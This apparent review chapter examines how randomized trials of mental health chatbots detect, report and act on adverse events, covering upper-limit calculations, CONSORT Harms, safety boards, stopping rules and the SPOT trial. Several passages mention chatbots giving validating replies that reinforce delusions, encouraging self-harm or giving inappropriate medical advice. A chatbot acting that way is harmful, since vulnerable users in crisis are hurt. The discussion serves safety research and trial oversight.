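A weekly survey asked participants whether they had experienced "any new adverse physical or mental health events." Those who answered yes described the event, and clinical researchers checked each description against the ISO 14155 definition of a serious adverse event. None met it. At least one adverse event occurred in 36.96% of the app group and 38.28% of the workbook group. Only one of the 190 event descriptions in the app group (0.5%, though the paper gives 0.05%) mentioned the app negatively, because it had not relieved the user's work stress. The investigators found no cause for concern in a planned safety check halfway through the trial. The paper does not mention a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB).

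The largest of the four trials tested a chatbot called Kai on university students in Israel. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that 336 students got Kai for 12 weeks, 331 got face-to-face group therapy and 328 went on a waiting list. The trial recorded no serious adverse events. Four students in the Kai group and five in group therapy had minor, temporary increases in distress. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 977 students. This trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders and people already in therapy. Software flagged conversations with possible signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed them.

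The symptom scores suggest that the count of distress increases left out many people. Shoshani and colleagues report that average anxiety in the group therapy arm rose from 7.47 to 8.65 on a scale with a maximum of 21. With 324 people in that arm, at least 19 must have become more anxious, even if each went from the lowest possible score to the highest, and the real number was probably much larger. The investigators clearly did not define an increase in distress as a worse score on the questionnaire.

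### What zero serious events could rule out

The trial recorded no serious events among Limbic's 322 users over six weeks. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk over that period is about 0.9%. Those users contributed about 37 person-years, so the limit is equivalent to about 81 serious events per 1,000 person-years. US adults report about nine suicide attempts per 1,000 people a year. If Limbic's users had attempted suicide at nine times that rate, the trial would still have had a 5% chance of recording no attempts.

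The table gives the same calculation for all four trials. The Therabot row shows what zero serious events would have meant in a group of that size.

| Chatbot | Users | Weeks | Person-years | Upper limit, share of users | Upper limit per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot, generative version | 81 | 2 | 3 | 3.7% | 970 |
| Therabot | 106 | 4 | 8 | 2.8% | 370 |
| Limbic Care | 322 | 6 | 37 | 0.9% | 81 |
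| Kai | 336 | 12 | 77 | 0.9% | 39 |

The four chatbot groups total 845 people and about 126 person-years. At the rate US adults report, we would expect only about one suicide attempt among them.

Even these figures overstate exposure, because they are calculated as if everyone used the chatbot throughout the trial. Limbic's users spent an average of 61 minutes in the app over the six weeks, or about 326 hours for the whole group, and only about five minutes each in the last week. One person who talked to a chatbot for an hour every night would reach the same total in eleven months. If the danger lies in very heavy use, the Limbic trial had little chance of detecting it. Kai's users were more active, averaging 83 minutes a week.

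The Limbic trial's comparison of all adverse events is weak for a different reason, which is that it could miss a small increase in serious harm. McFadyen and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 9 in favor of no difference, meaning the data were about nine times as likely if the groups had the same rate as under the alternative they tested. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points fewer people with events in the app group to 7 points more. The events also included infections, injuries and family conflicts. If the app had caused a suicidal crisis in three of its users, the share with an adverse event would have risen by less than one percentage point.

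### Conflicting accounts of Therabot's safety record

Two papers from 2026 contradict each other on whether the Therabot trial reported adverse events. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral*, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues write that Heinz and colleagues "noted no adverse events," and use this to support the view that chatbots with proper safeguards can enter mental health care without immediate harm. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that the trial did report adverse events, such as inappropriate medical advice.

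Heinz and colleagues reported 15 interventions over safety concerns and 13 corrected replies, which matches neither description. A bad reply is a fault in the product, which ISO 14155 calls a device deficiency. It leads to an adverse event only if the user's health is then harmed. Suicidal thoughts could count as an adverse event if they are new or worse than before, but many people with depression already have them, so investigators would need to know each person's baseline. The 15 interventions are therefore not a count of adverse events, but they are a poor basis for saying that there were none. Readers who knew the trial only from Tulbure and colleagues would not know that staff had to intervene.

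Tulbure and colleagues also report no adverse events in their own pilot, which combined group therapy with a chatbot built on the language model Claude. Nineteen students started and 17 finished. Zero events among 17 people gives an upper limit of about 16% for the adverse event rate. The pilot excluded students who had a current psychiatric disorder, had suicidal thoughts or took psychiatric medication.

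### How often trials report adverse events at all

Most trials of mental health apps don't report adverse events. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials of mental health apps* (Linardon et al., 2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials did. When a paper doesn't mention adverse events, readers can't tell whether none occurred or the researchers didn't ask about them.

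The same review found that symptoms worsened in 6.7% of people in app groups. The odds of deterioration were 0.79 times those in control groups, a difference that could be due to chance. This is useful evidence that apps don't commonly make people worse. However, it comes from the minority of trials that reported deterioration, and a worse questionnaire score is far more common than a suicide attempt.

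Trials that do report adverse events often define them differently. In *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Gómez Bergin and colleagues (2023) looked at trials in a public registry and found no consistent practice for defining and recording these events.

Adverse-event monitoring has not improved much in studies of generative chatbots. Olisaeloka and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2025 and found 21 such studies. Only two, the Woebot and Therabot trials, described a formal monitoring process, and none of the 21 defined adverse events. The reviewers conclude that crises and safety failures most likely went undetected. The Limbic trial, published later, used the ISO definition of serious adverse events but let participants decide what counted as an ordinary one.

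The small study *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* defined adverse events in advance as any unintended worsening of a patient's mental state, including clinically significant worsening of psychotic symptoms, suicidal thoughts with an increased risk of suicide, and greater anxiety and agitation. A facilitator attended every session, recorded how the patient reacted and could alert the patient's psychiatrist. Investigators also measured symptoms with a standard psychiatric rating scale before and after treatment. Few chatbot trials could put a facilitator in every session, but any trial could define adverse events this specifically.

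### Who never entered the trials

All four trials above excluded some of the people most likely to come to harm. Investigators have good ethical reasons not to test an unproven program on someone who may be about to attempt suicide, but these exclusions make the results hard to apply to a product that anyone can download.

Excluding vulnerable people from a trial is most misleading when a chatbot harms only them. Suppose a chatbot triggers a psychotic episode in 1 of every 100 users who have had psychosis before, and never in anyone else. If 2% of its public users have such a history, it will cause one episode for every 5,000 users. A trial that excludes people with a history of psychosis will find none of these cases, even if it enrolls a million people.

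Investigators also can't be sure that the exclusions worked. The Limbic trial relied on people to report their own risk of self-harm in a screening questionnaire for a paid study, and some people at risk probably said they were not. This makes the trial a little more realistic, but a separate upper limit can't be calculated for these people because nobody knows how many there were.

Trials could instead admit people at higher risk under closer supervision, as the schizophrenia study did, or exclude only those in immediate danger. The Woebot trial came closer to the second approach by allowing people with suicidal thoughts to join if they had no plan or intent and had not attempted suicide in the past year.

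### Questions that miss events

An open question about whether anything bad has happened, like the one in the Limbic survey, lets participants decide what to mention. It can catch harms that nobody anticipated. But a participant whose long-standing suicidal thoughts have become more frequent may not see this as a "new" event, and may not want to type it into a survey. Someone who has become dependent on the chatbot may not see the dependence as a health problem.

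Structured questions cover specific events. The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, for example, has separate questions about wishing to be dead, suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts. The Therabot registration lists this scale as a way to decide whom to exclude. If investigators gave it to both groups again during and after a trial, they could directly compare the groups' suicidal thoughts and attempts. Asking about specific events usually finds more of them, though many will be unrelated to the chatbot.

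The Limbic trial already had some of this information because participants filled in the PHQ-9 every week, including the ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm. The paper reports the average total score in each group, which can fall even if a few people's suicidal thoughts become much worse. Comparing the answers to the ninth item would have required no extra questions.

Someone who has died or is too ill can't answer either kind of question. To find out about those events, investigators have to contact a relative or check hospital and death records, and the papers on the Woebot and Limbic trials don't describe either step.

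### People who stop answering

In the Limbic trial, 55 of the 322 app users did not complete the final survey. If two of them had been in the hospital after a suicide attempt, the rate of serious events among app users would have been 0.6%, but the trial would still have recorded none. Shoshani and colleagues were missing a larger share of data in the Kai trial, with no three-month follow-up for 116 of the 329 students assigned to Kai, more than a third.

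McFadyen and colleagues used multiple imputation to fill in missing reports of adverse events. A statistical model used each person's initial characteristics and any events they had reported earlier to predict whether they would have reported an event in the week they missed. The investigators repeated this ten times and combined the results, so the final estimate reflected some of the uncertainty. This method works if people who skip a survey are similar to people with the same characteristics and history who answer it, but it fails if people skip the survey because of the event itself. The model also learns only from reported events, so it can't reveal a type of harm that kept everyone who experienced it from reporting it.

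About 83% of participants in each Limbic group completed the last survey, but similar dropout rates do not rule out bias, because people may have left the workbook group out of boredom and the app group because it upset them. The protocol had called for comparing the people who completed the study in each group to check for this kind of bias. The investigators dropped that comparison on the grounds that the app and the workbook might affect dropout differently. That is a fair objection to the comparison as a statistical test, but it is also the reason to find out why people left. Investigators would learn more about this from a short call to everyone who stopped answering than from a statistical model.

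Investigators can also remove the worst-affected people during the analysis. When McFadyen and colleagues explored which patterns of use were associated with improvement, they excluded nine participants with extreme changes in symptoms because they considered such changes likely to be measurement errors. This is common practice when estimating an average effect, and it did not alter the count of adverse events. In a study of rare harms, however, investigators should contact anyone whose symptoms suddenly become much worse.

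### Deciding what caused an event

A small trial has too few serious events to meaningfully compare the totals in the two groups, so any conclusion about harm from them depends on someone's judgment of each case.

In the Limbic trial, much of that judgment came from the participants, since the paper counts how many of their descriptions mentioned the app. Users may blame the app for a bad week that would have happened anyway, or blame stress at work for isolation that the chatbot caused. The second error seems more likely with a product that people enjoy. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that language models tend to produce agreeable, validating replies, which can reinforce delusional thinking. A user whose false beliefs the chatbot supports might well rate it as helpful.

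Limbic's users could rate their conversations as helpful, unhelpful or harmful. They marked one of the 1,222 rated conversations as harmful, and a cognitive behavioral therapist who reviewed it judged the chatbot's behavior benign. The paper's counts for the three ratings add up to only 721, so it is unclear how users rated the other 501. People in a crisis may also be the least likely to rate their conversations.

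It also matters who classifies the events. Limbic funded its trial and employed most of the investigators, who knew which participants had the app. Woebot Health employed the investigators in its own trial. In a trial with no serious events, reclassifying one event as serious would change the headline result, though this doesn't mean that anyone misclassified an event. It would be better for clinicians from outside the company to review each description without knowing which group the person was in, after someone has deleted any mention of the app.

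### When staff prevent the harm being measured

If staff see that a participant is suicidal, they have to act, and their help then becomes part of what the trial is testing. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot with a team of clinicians supervising its replies, so the results may not hold for Therabot alone. Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health."

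Supervision of this kind can hide even a large harm. Suppose a chatbot doubles the risk of a suicide attempt over three months, from 0.5% to 1%, but staff prevent half of all attempts in the chatbot group. The rate in that group falls to 0.5%, the same as in an unsupervised control group, so the trial will find no difference however many people it enrolls. If the company then sells the chatbot without the staff, its users will have twice the risk. If staff in the trial prevent four in ten attempts instead of half, the rate in the chatbot group is 0.6%. Detecting that increase takes about 86,000 people per group, compared with 4,700 if nobody intervenes.

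Valley News (2026) reported in August that Therabot was available only in approved research studies, while other apps that call themselves AI therapists could already be downloaded. Olisaeloka and colleagues think reading every conversation is unlikely to work on a large scale, and suggest software that picks out risky conversations for human review. If a company plans to use such a system after launch, its trial should use the same one, with the same number of staff per user and the same response times. The results would then at least apply to the product that people will get.

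Investigators can also report how much the monitoring affected participants' outcomes. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and no case met the criteria for contacting the participant. Since staff never stepped in after an alert, they can't have prevented much harm that way. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, which could have affected outcomes considerably. To estimate that effect, readers would need to know what prompted each intervention, what staff did and what happened to the person afterward.

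The choice of control group can help too. People on a waiting list get no monitoring, so only the chatbot group gets any protection from staff. In the Woebot trial, the same screening program covered both versions of the app and offered the same helplines. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone. A much larger trial with this design could compare a therapy chatbot both with no chatbot and with the general assistant that many people would otherwise use.

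### What the CONSORT Harms guideline asks for

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, and many medical journals require it. Its main version long had only a single item about harms. Junqueira and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, modified 13 of its items and added three new ones so that papers would cover harms as thoroughly as benefits. Among other things, the guideline asks investigators to:

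- define the harms they planned to measure, and say how and when they assessed them;
- say whether and how they identified harms they had not planned for;
- give the results for each group, preferably as absolute numbers as well as ratios;
- state explicitly if no harms occurred;
- explain why they left any outcome out of the paper, and say where readers can find the data.

McFadyen and colleagues do fairly well by this standard. They give the exact wording of their question, say how often they asked it, report the results for both groups and state that there were no serious events. They name three broad categories of event (physical health, mental health and life stressors), but the main text doesn't say how many of each occurred in each group. A fall in physical health events could therefore hide an increase in mental health events. Campellone and colleagues state that there were no serious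 or device-related events, but they don't give the number of other adverse events, so readers can't judge how sensitive their monitoring was. If a two-week trial of 160 adults had recorded no colds, headaches or bad days, for example, that would suggest the investigators were missing events.

The guideline covers what investigators report but lets them decide how thoroughly to look for harms. McFadyen and colleagues could have asked their question only once, at the end of the six weeks, and still followed the guideline by reporting that they had done so. They would probably have found fewer events, and the app would have looked safer.

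## Safety boards and stopping rules

A reporting guideline improves what people learn after a trial, but someone also has to notice in time to act if suicide attempts build up in the chatbot group during the trial. The investigators usually can't, because they avoid looking at results by group until the end. A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) reviews those results while the trial is running. Of the four trials in the previous section, at least three either had no board or didn't mention one.

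### Who sits on a board and what it sees

The FDA calls these boards data monitoring committees. Its current advice is in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The FDA's proposed replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is still a draft. In July 2026 the FDA described the draft as neither final nor in effect, and in September it still listed the 2006 version as final. Both are recommendations, so companies don't have to follow them.

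A board can have as few as three members. Most are clinicians who know the condition, and at least one is a statistician. The FDA suggests adding an ethicist when risks are unusually high, and sometimes someone with the condition or a close relative. Under the 2024 draft, trial organizers should also consider whether the board needs a technology expert. A chatbot trial clearly needs one, because a psychiatrist and a statistician may not realize that a software update has changed the treatment. Members shouldn't be investigators in the trial, have other financial ties to the company or hold strong views about the product. *Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers*, a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, had an independent board of three, so a board is feasible for a digital mental health program.

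Participants in a chatbot trial and the staff who deal with them usually know who is in which group. But only the board and the statistician who prepares its reports should see the totals for each group. If investigators learned that six of the first eight suicide attempts were in the chatbot group, they might watch chatbot users more closely or recruit different people, and either would distort the rest of the trial. The board therefore discusses recruitment and dropout with the company in an open session, then compares the groups in a closed one.

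Some trials label the groups only as A and B, even for the safety board. The FDA recommends telling board members which group is which, because they need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. They also need to see whether symptoms are improving so they can weigh the harms against the benefits.

The board's written charter sets out how often members meet, how many must attend, what data they receive, how they handle conflicts of interest and which analyses they will do. Everyone should agree to it before the first interim analysis (the first comparison of the groups while the trial is running), and ideally before anyone enrolls, so that people can't adjust the rules to suit the results. The FDA advises against letting the board decide whether an event meets the trial's definition of, for example, a suicide attempt. A separate committee that doesn't know which group the person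 was in should decide that.

After most meetings, the board recommends that the trial continue unchanged. It can also recommend changing who may enroll, warning participants about a new risk, suspending the trial until some uncertainty is resolved, or stopping it. But the sponsor makes the final decision, and in a commercial chatbot trial the sponsor is often the company that hopes to sell the product. A charter could limit this conflict of interest by requiring the company to send every safety recommendation to the ethics committee within a few days.

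### When a trial needs a board

US regulations require a safety board only for certain emergency research in which patients can't give consent. For other trials, whether to have one is a matter of judgment. In 2006 the FDA considered boards generally unnecessary for short trials of symptom relief, which describes most chatbot trials. But it made an exception for trials whose participants are at elevated risk of death or another serious outcome, even if the trial measures something milder. Many trials in people with depression fit that exception. In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA "strongly recommends" a board whenever participants are at risk of serious illness or death.

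A safety board can be useless if the trial is too short. The Woebot trial reported in *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) enrolled everyone within 24 days, followed each person for two weeks, and had no interim analyses. It would have ended before a board that met every three months could stop it. For short trials with important safety concerns, the FDA suggests building in pauses so that the board can review one batch of participants before the next starts.

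### How boards differ from ethics committees and chat monitors

An ethics committee, known in the US as an institutional review board, decides whether a study may go ahead and whether new information makes it unacceptable. It generally doesn't see results by group. Its oversight can also be light. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a study of Sona, a generative chatbot. An ethics board classed the study as exempt under federal research rules, and the paper calls Sona a "benign wellness tool." In the study's second phase, which enrolled people with at least mild symptoms, 172 of 650 participants (26.5%) triggered at least one suicide-risk alert within 30 days.

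If someone seems to be in danger, staff who monitor chats can phone them that night, which a safety board can't do. But as in the Therabot trial, these staff have no comparable count of crises in the control group, so they can't tell whether the chatbot makes crises more common. A large trial needs both chat monitoring and a safety board.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

If a chatbot neither helps nor harms users, a single comparison with a control group has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference at the usual level. With repeated, equally spaced looks at the data, the probability of at least one such false alarm rises to about 8% for two looks, 11% for three, 14% for five and 19% for ten. Five separate trials would have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The figure for five looks at one trial is lower because each look includes all the earlier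 data.

About half of these false alarms would point toward harm and half toward benefit. To keep the total at 5%, statisticians set a stopping boundary, a threshold that is harder to cross than the usual one for at least some of the looks. There are three classic versions:

- Stuart Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every look.
- Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's boundary is extremely strict at first and close to the usual 5% level at the end.
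- The Haybittle–Peto boundary requires very strong evidence at every interim look, often a p-value below 0.001, and leaves the final test almost unchanged.

The table shows the two-sided p-value that a result must fall below at each of five equally spaced looks.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0084 | 0.001 |
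| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 (final) | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easiest to stop early, but it sets a stricter threshold for the final analysis. A trial that reaches its planned end with a p-value of 0.03 has a significant result under the other two boundaries but not under Pocock's.

The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds in the table require investigators to know in advance how many looks there will be and when. Boards often can't keep to this schedule, especially if events arrive slowly or worrying news about a similar chatbot prompts an extra meeting. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem in 1983 with alpha spending. Alpha is the total false-alarm probability, here 5%, and investigators decide beforehand how much of it to use by each stage of the trial. They measure progress by the share of expected events that have occurred. At the halfway point,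 a plan modeled on O'Brien–Fleming has used about 0.3 of the 5 percentage points, while one modeled on Pocock has used about 3.1. The statistician then calculates the threshold for each look when it happens.

### Why boundaries for harm are often looser

The FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less rigorous proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Wrongly stopping for benefit can put a useless treatment into wide use, while wrongly stopping for harm may deprive patients of a good treatment but doesn't expose more participants to a danger the board already suspects. A charter might therefore use an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for benefit and a Pocock boundary for harm, or accept a higher total risk of false alarms for harm.

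The FDA makes an exception if the treatment also seems to work. If a chatbot clearly relieves depression but suicide attempts are slightly more common among its users, the board may need a precise estimate of the increase to judge whether the benefits outweigh it. Getting that estimate could mean letting the trial continue.

Stopping boundaries are guides, and the board can use its own judgment when a result crosses one. The FDA points out that many harms can't be specified in advance, so the board should see all types of adverse event by trial group. It also has to consider how many types it is comparing, because some will look alarming by chance.

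### Nine events out of ten

Suppose a trial has groups of equal size and follows everyone for the same time. When the board first meets, there have been ten suicide attempts, nine of them in the chatbot group. If the chatbot is harmless, each attempt is equally likely to fall in either group, independently of the others, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely ways to divide the ten attempts. Ten of these put nine attempts in the chatbot group and one puts all ten there, so the one-sided probability of a split at least this bad for the chatbot is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%.

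That figure is strong enough evidence for the board to act that day, although it is not the probability that the chatbot is harmless, which also depends on what the board knew beforehand. The board could sensibly recommend suspending enrollment while an independent team urgently checks the events. Current users may need to stop too, but staff should offer them other support first, since abruptly removing a chatbot could harm someone who depends on it.

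The most important check is whether investigators looked equally hard for attempts in both groups. Staff who read chats can learn of attempts that nobody would have discovered in the control group. If five of the nine attempts in the chatbot group came to light only through chats, the fair comparison is four in that group against one in the control group. If the chatbot were harmless, a split at least that uneven against it would still have a 19% chance of occurring. The board should also read the transcripts and confirm each person's group and chatbot version. If the imbalance remains after these checks and no large benefit offsets it, the board should generally recommend stopping.

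A given split of events is weaker evidence of harm if the board checks the data more than once. Suppose the board plans to act if at least 9 of the first 10 events occur in the chatbot group or, at its next meeting, if at least 15 of the first 20 do. If the chatbot is harmless, the second threshold alone has a 2.1% chance of being met, but the chance of a false alarm at either meeting is 2.7%.

Suppose the charter plans five looks, with the first after 10 of 50 expected events. The Pocock boundary in the table sets a one-sided probability threshold of about 0.8% at each look. Nine out of ten narrowly fails to cross it, but ten out of ten would. Under O'Brien–Fleming, even ten out of ten isn't enough at the first look. If the charter instead accepts a 5% total chance of a false alarm for harm alone, the Pocock threshold rises to about 1.7%, and nine out of ten is enough. The same data can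 therefore lead to different recommendations depending on the rule the charter set before the trial.

Comparing many kinds of event weakens the evidence further. If the board looks at 20 unrelated types of event with ten cases each, there is a 19% chance that at least one type will split nine to one or worse against the chatbot, even if the chatbot is harmless. The board should therefore be more worried by a lopsided count of suicide attempts, which it was watching from the start, than by an equally lopsided count of migraines.

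A less extreme split is not reassuring either. If the chatbot doubles the risk of an attempt, the board has only about a 10% chance of seeing nine or more of the first ten attempts in the chatbot group at its first look.

### A Bayesian rule for a study without a control group

If a study has no control group, its board must compare the number of events with a base rate from elsewhere. The FDA's draft mentions such studies only briefly, but accepts that boards can be useful in them. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, nonetheless complained that the draft doesn't appear to contemplate trials without control arms, according to RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes*.

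Bayesian methods suit this situation because they combine earlier knowledge with new data. Let R be the rate of suicide attempts among chatbot users divided by the base rate, so that R = 1 means no effect. Before the study, the board might describe its beliefs with a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 2. This centers R on 1 but leaves room for much higher or lower values. It carries as much weight as having already seen two attempts when two were expected. If users then make x attempts when E were expected, the updated distribution is:

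R ~ Gamma(2 + x, 2 + E)

The first parameter is the shape and the second is the rate, so the average estimate of R is (2 + x)/(2 + E).

Among 1,000 people with depression who use a chatbot for three months, we would expect five attempts at the base rate of 0.5% from the earlier example. If the charter calls for a pause once there is at least a 90% probability that R is above 1, six attempts would trigger the rule halfway through, when 2.5 were expected, and nine would trigger it at the end. With nine attempts at the end, the average estimate of R would be about 1.6, with an 18% probability that the chatbot has more than doubled the risk.

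If the board applied the rule only at the end, a harmless chatbot would trigger it about 7% of the time and one that doubles the risk about 67% of the time. The rule looks far more efficient than a randomized trial with 4,700 people per group, but its accuracy depends entirely on knowing the base rate. If these users would have made 7.5 attempts without the chatbot instead of five, a harmless chatbot would trigger a pause in about a third of studies. If they would have made only 2.5, a chatbot that doubled their risk would trigger a pause just 7% of the time. Published base rates differ by much more than this, so a pause is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of harm.

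Extra looks at the data don't change what the 90% probability means, because it depends only on the data and the starting beliefs. But each extra look gives a harmless chatbot another chance to trigger a pause, so investigators should simulate the rule with the planned number of looks before the study starts, using several plausible base rates.

### Pausing after a single harmful reply

All of these rules need several events, but one event is sometimes enough for the board to act. A single suicide attempt usually reveals little about whether the chatbot caused it, because some participants would attempt suicide anyway. But if the transcript shows that the chatbot encouraged the attempt or described a method, the board has direct evidence of a dangerous fault.

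A charter can therefore require a pause after any serious event to which a reply probably contributed, but it must define what counts as contributing. Encouraging self-harm, supporting a delusion and discouraging someone from seeking help are fairly clear cases. Missing a vague hint is harder to classify, and counting every missed hint could constantly halt a large trial. Clinicians from outside the company should judge each event within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours, and the charter should state what the company must show before the trial resumes.

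### Halting when the model changes

The simplest way to handle changes to the model is to prohibit them. Back, Choi and Youn (2026), in *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, plan a four-week trial of an AI coach for 86 elite athletes with competition anxiety. Before the first person is randomized, they will freeze the speech model, the dialogue component and the content library, and record a version number in the trial registry. They won't modify the coach based on anything they learn during the trial.

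Freezing the model is harder if another company controls it. In the Woebot trial, the generative features ran on language models hosted by Microsoft. A developer in that position should have the host promise in the contract to keep the version available, or at least to give advance notice of any change. The charter can then require the trial to halt new enrollment and generative replies when the model changes, repeat its safety tests, and resume only with the board's agreement.

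The FDA has a related tool, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes to a device so that the FDA can approve them in advance. These plans mainly cover products on the market, so a trial still needs its own rule for when to pause.

Freezing the model can also conflict with participants' safety. If staff discover that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about overdoses, they should fix it, even though this changes the treatment being tested. The board then has to decide how to count earlier events. If the count returns to zero after every fix, a company could update the chatbot every few weeks and never reach a stopping boundary. The board should therefore keep a running total for the whole trial as well as one for each version. It should compare each version with control participants from the same period, because the season or a change in recruitment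 could also affect the number of suicide attempts.

### How quickly someone should read the chats

Studies differ widely in how quickly staff review conversations and respond to alerts. A language model screened each transcript from Sona as soon as the conversation ended. Glasner and colleagues report that clinicians began trying to contact people an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, and always within an hour. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, staff reviewed every alert within two hours. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, automated safeguards ran during conversations, but two researchers read the transcripts only twice a week, so a reply the software missed could go unnoticed for days. In the Woebot trial, software checked every generated reply before the user saw it, but Campellone and colleagues read the replies only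 after the trial ended.

Even the Sona figure leaves out some of the delay. Screening began only after a conversation ended, so someone could describe a suicide plan early in a two-hour chat and no alert would go out until the chat ended. Clinicians were on duty 24 hours a day but only five days a week, and they reached 73 of the 172 people who triggered alerts (42%). A charter should therefore limit the time from a dangerous message to a human response, require weekend staffing, and require staff to report how many people they reached.

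Staffing can limit the size of the trial. The Sona study generated 284 alerts from 650 people in 30 days. At that rate, 4,700 chatbot users would generate about 6,000 alerts in three months. If staff fall behind on alerts, the safest response is to slow enrollment until they catch up. Relaxing the deadline for handling alerts partway through would change both the protection participants receive and the treatment the trial is testing.

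### The dispute over stopping early

The case for stopping early is that participants agreed to take part when nobody knew whether the chatbot was harmful. Once the board has good evidence that it is, asking them to continue uses them to measure the harm more precisely. In the earlier example of a trial large enough to detect a doubling of suicide attempts, investigators expect about 70 attempts in all. If the doubling is real and the trial continues from the 10th attempt to the 70th, about 40 of the next 60 attempts will be in the chatbot group and 20 in the control group, so the chatbot will have caused about 20 of the 60.

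The argument against stopping early is that it leaves a very imprecise result. With nine attempts in the chatbot group and one in the control group, the estimated risk ratio is 9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 390. The estimate also tends to be too high, because a trial is most likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the harm. If the chatbot actually doubles the risk, every trial that stops on a split of nine to one or worse will estimate a ratio of at least 9. The company can reasonably argue that the figure isn't credible, and regulators may find it hard to say how dangerous the product is.

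That uncertainty could lead to more deaths than the trial would. If a million people with depression use a chatbot that doubles a 0.5% three-month risk of a suicide attempt, it will cause 5,000 extra attempts in that time. Stopping a trial of a new drug usually keeps most people from taking it, but a chatbot may already be in app stores. Participants who lose access through the trial can then download the same product and use it without clinicians monitoring them.

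This is a good argument for measuring harm carefully, but it doesn't justify keeping participants on a chatbot that is probably causing suicide attempts. Investigators can stop offering the chatbot and keep following both groups to the planned end date. They won't learn much more about the risk during use, but they can find out whether it persists afterward and whether they missed earlier events. If the evidence is weaker, the board can recommend telling participants about the possible risk and asking them to consent again. If a company keeps selling a chatbot after a trial has stopped for harm, regulators should not delay action because the confidence interval is wide.

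## Large randomized trials built to measure safety

A safety board can act only on the events a trial records, and none of the chatbot trials described so far was large enough to record more than a handful of suicide attempts. Trials of other treatments have been large enough to detect uncommon harms. One tested an online program for people with frequent suicidal thoughts, and those offered it harmed themselves more often than those who weren't.

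### An online program that appeared to increase self-harm

Dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) is an intensive talking treatment that teaches people to tolerate painful emotions and resist harmful urges. It reduces repeated self-harm among people who volunteer for it. Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist at Kaiser Permanente Washington, wanted to know whether a much cheaper version could help everyone at risk. In *SPOT*, a talk about how the trial came about, Simon put the break-even cost at about $90 per person, because hospital care after self-harm cost about $9,000 and the team hoped to prevent one event for every 100 people.

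The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial (SPOT) ran in four US health systems. Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016), in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, describe how software searched health records every week for adults who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days of the past two weeks. It immediately assigned each person at random, without asking for consent, to one of three groups:

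- usual care, with no contact from the study;
- an offer of care management, in which a clinician regularly checked the person's suicide risk and recommended follow-up care;
- an offer of skills training, which taught four DBT skills through online videos and exercises, with messages of encouragement from a coach.

The programs ran for up to a year, mostly through the health systems' online messaging. The investigators counted self-harm over 18 months using health records, insurance claims and death certificates, so participants didn't have to answer surveys. They planned for 6,500 people per group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in self-harm. They hoped to show a benefit, but their statistical test could also detect an increase.

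*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial that randomized 18,882 people. Of the 18,644 with at least some follow-up, 540 harmed themselves, 45 fatally.

| Group | People | Self-harm events | Risk over 18 months | Hazard ratio (97.5% interval) | Ever took part | Took part beyond 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | 3.10% | – | – | – |
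| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 3.27% | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) | 31% | 17% |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 3.92% | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) | 39% | 2% |

The intervals are slightly wider than the usual 95% because the investigators compared two programs with usual care. The 3.10% figure for usual care comes from Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022). The paper's abstract gives 3.27%, which appears to be an error because it is the care management figure and doesn't fit the event counts.

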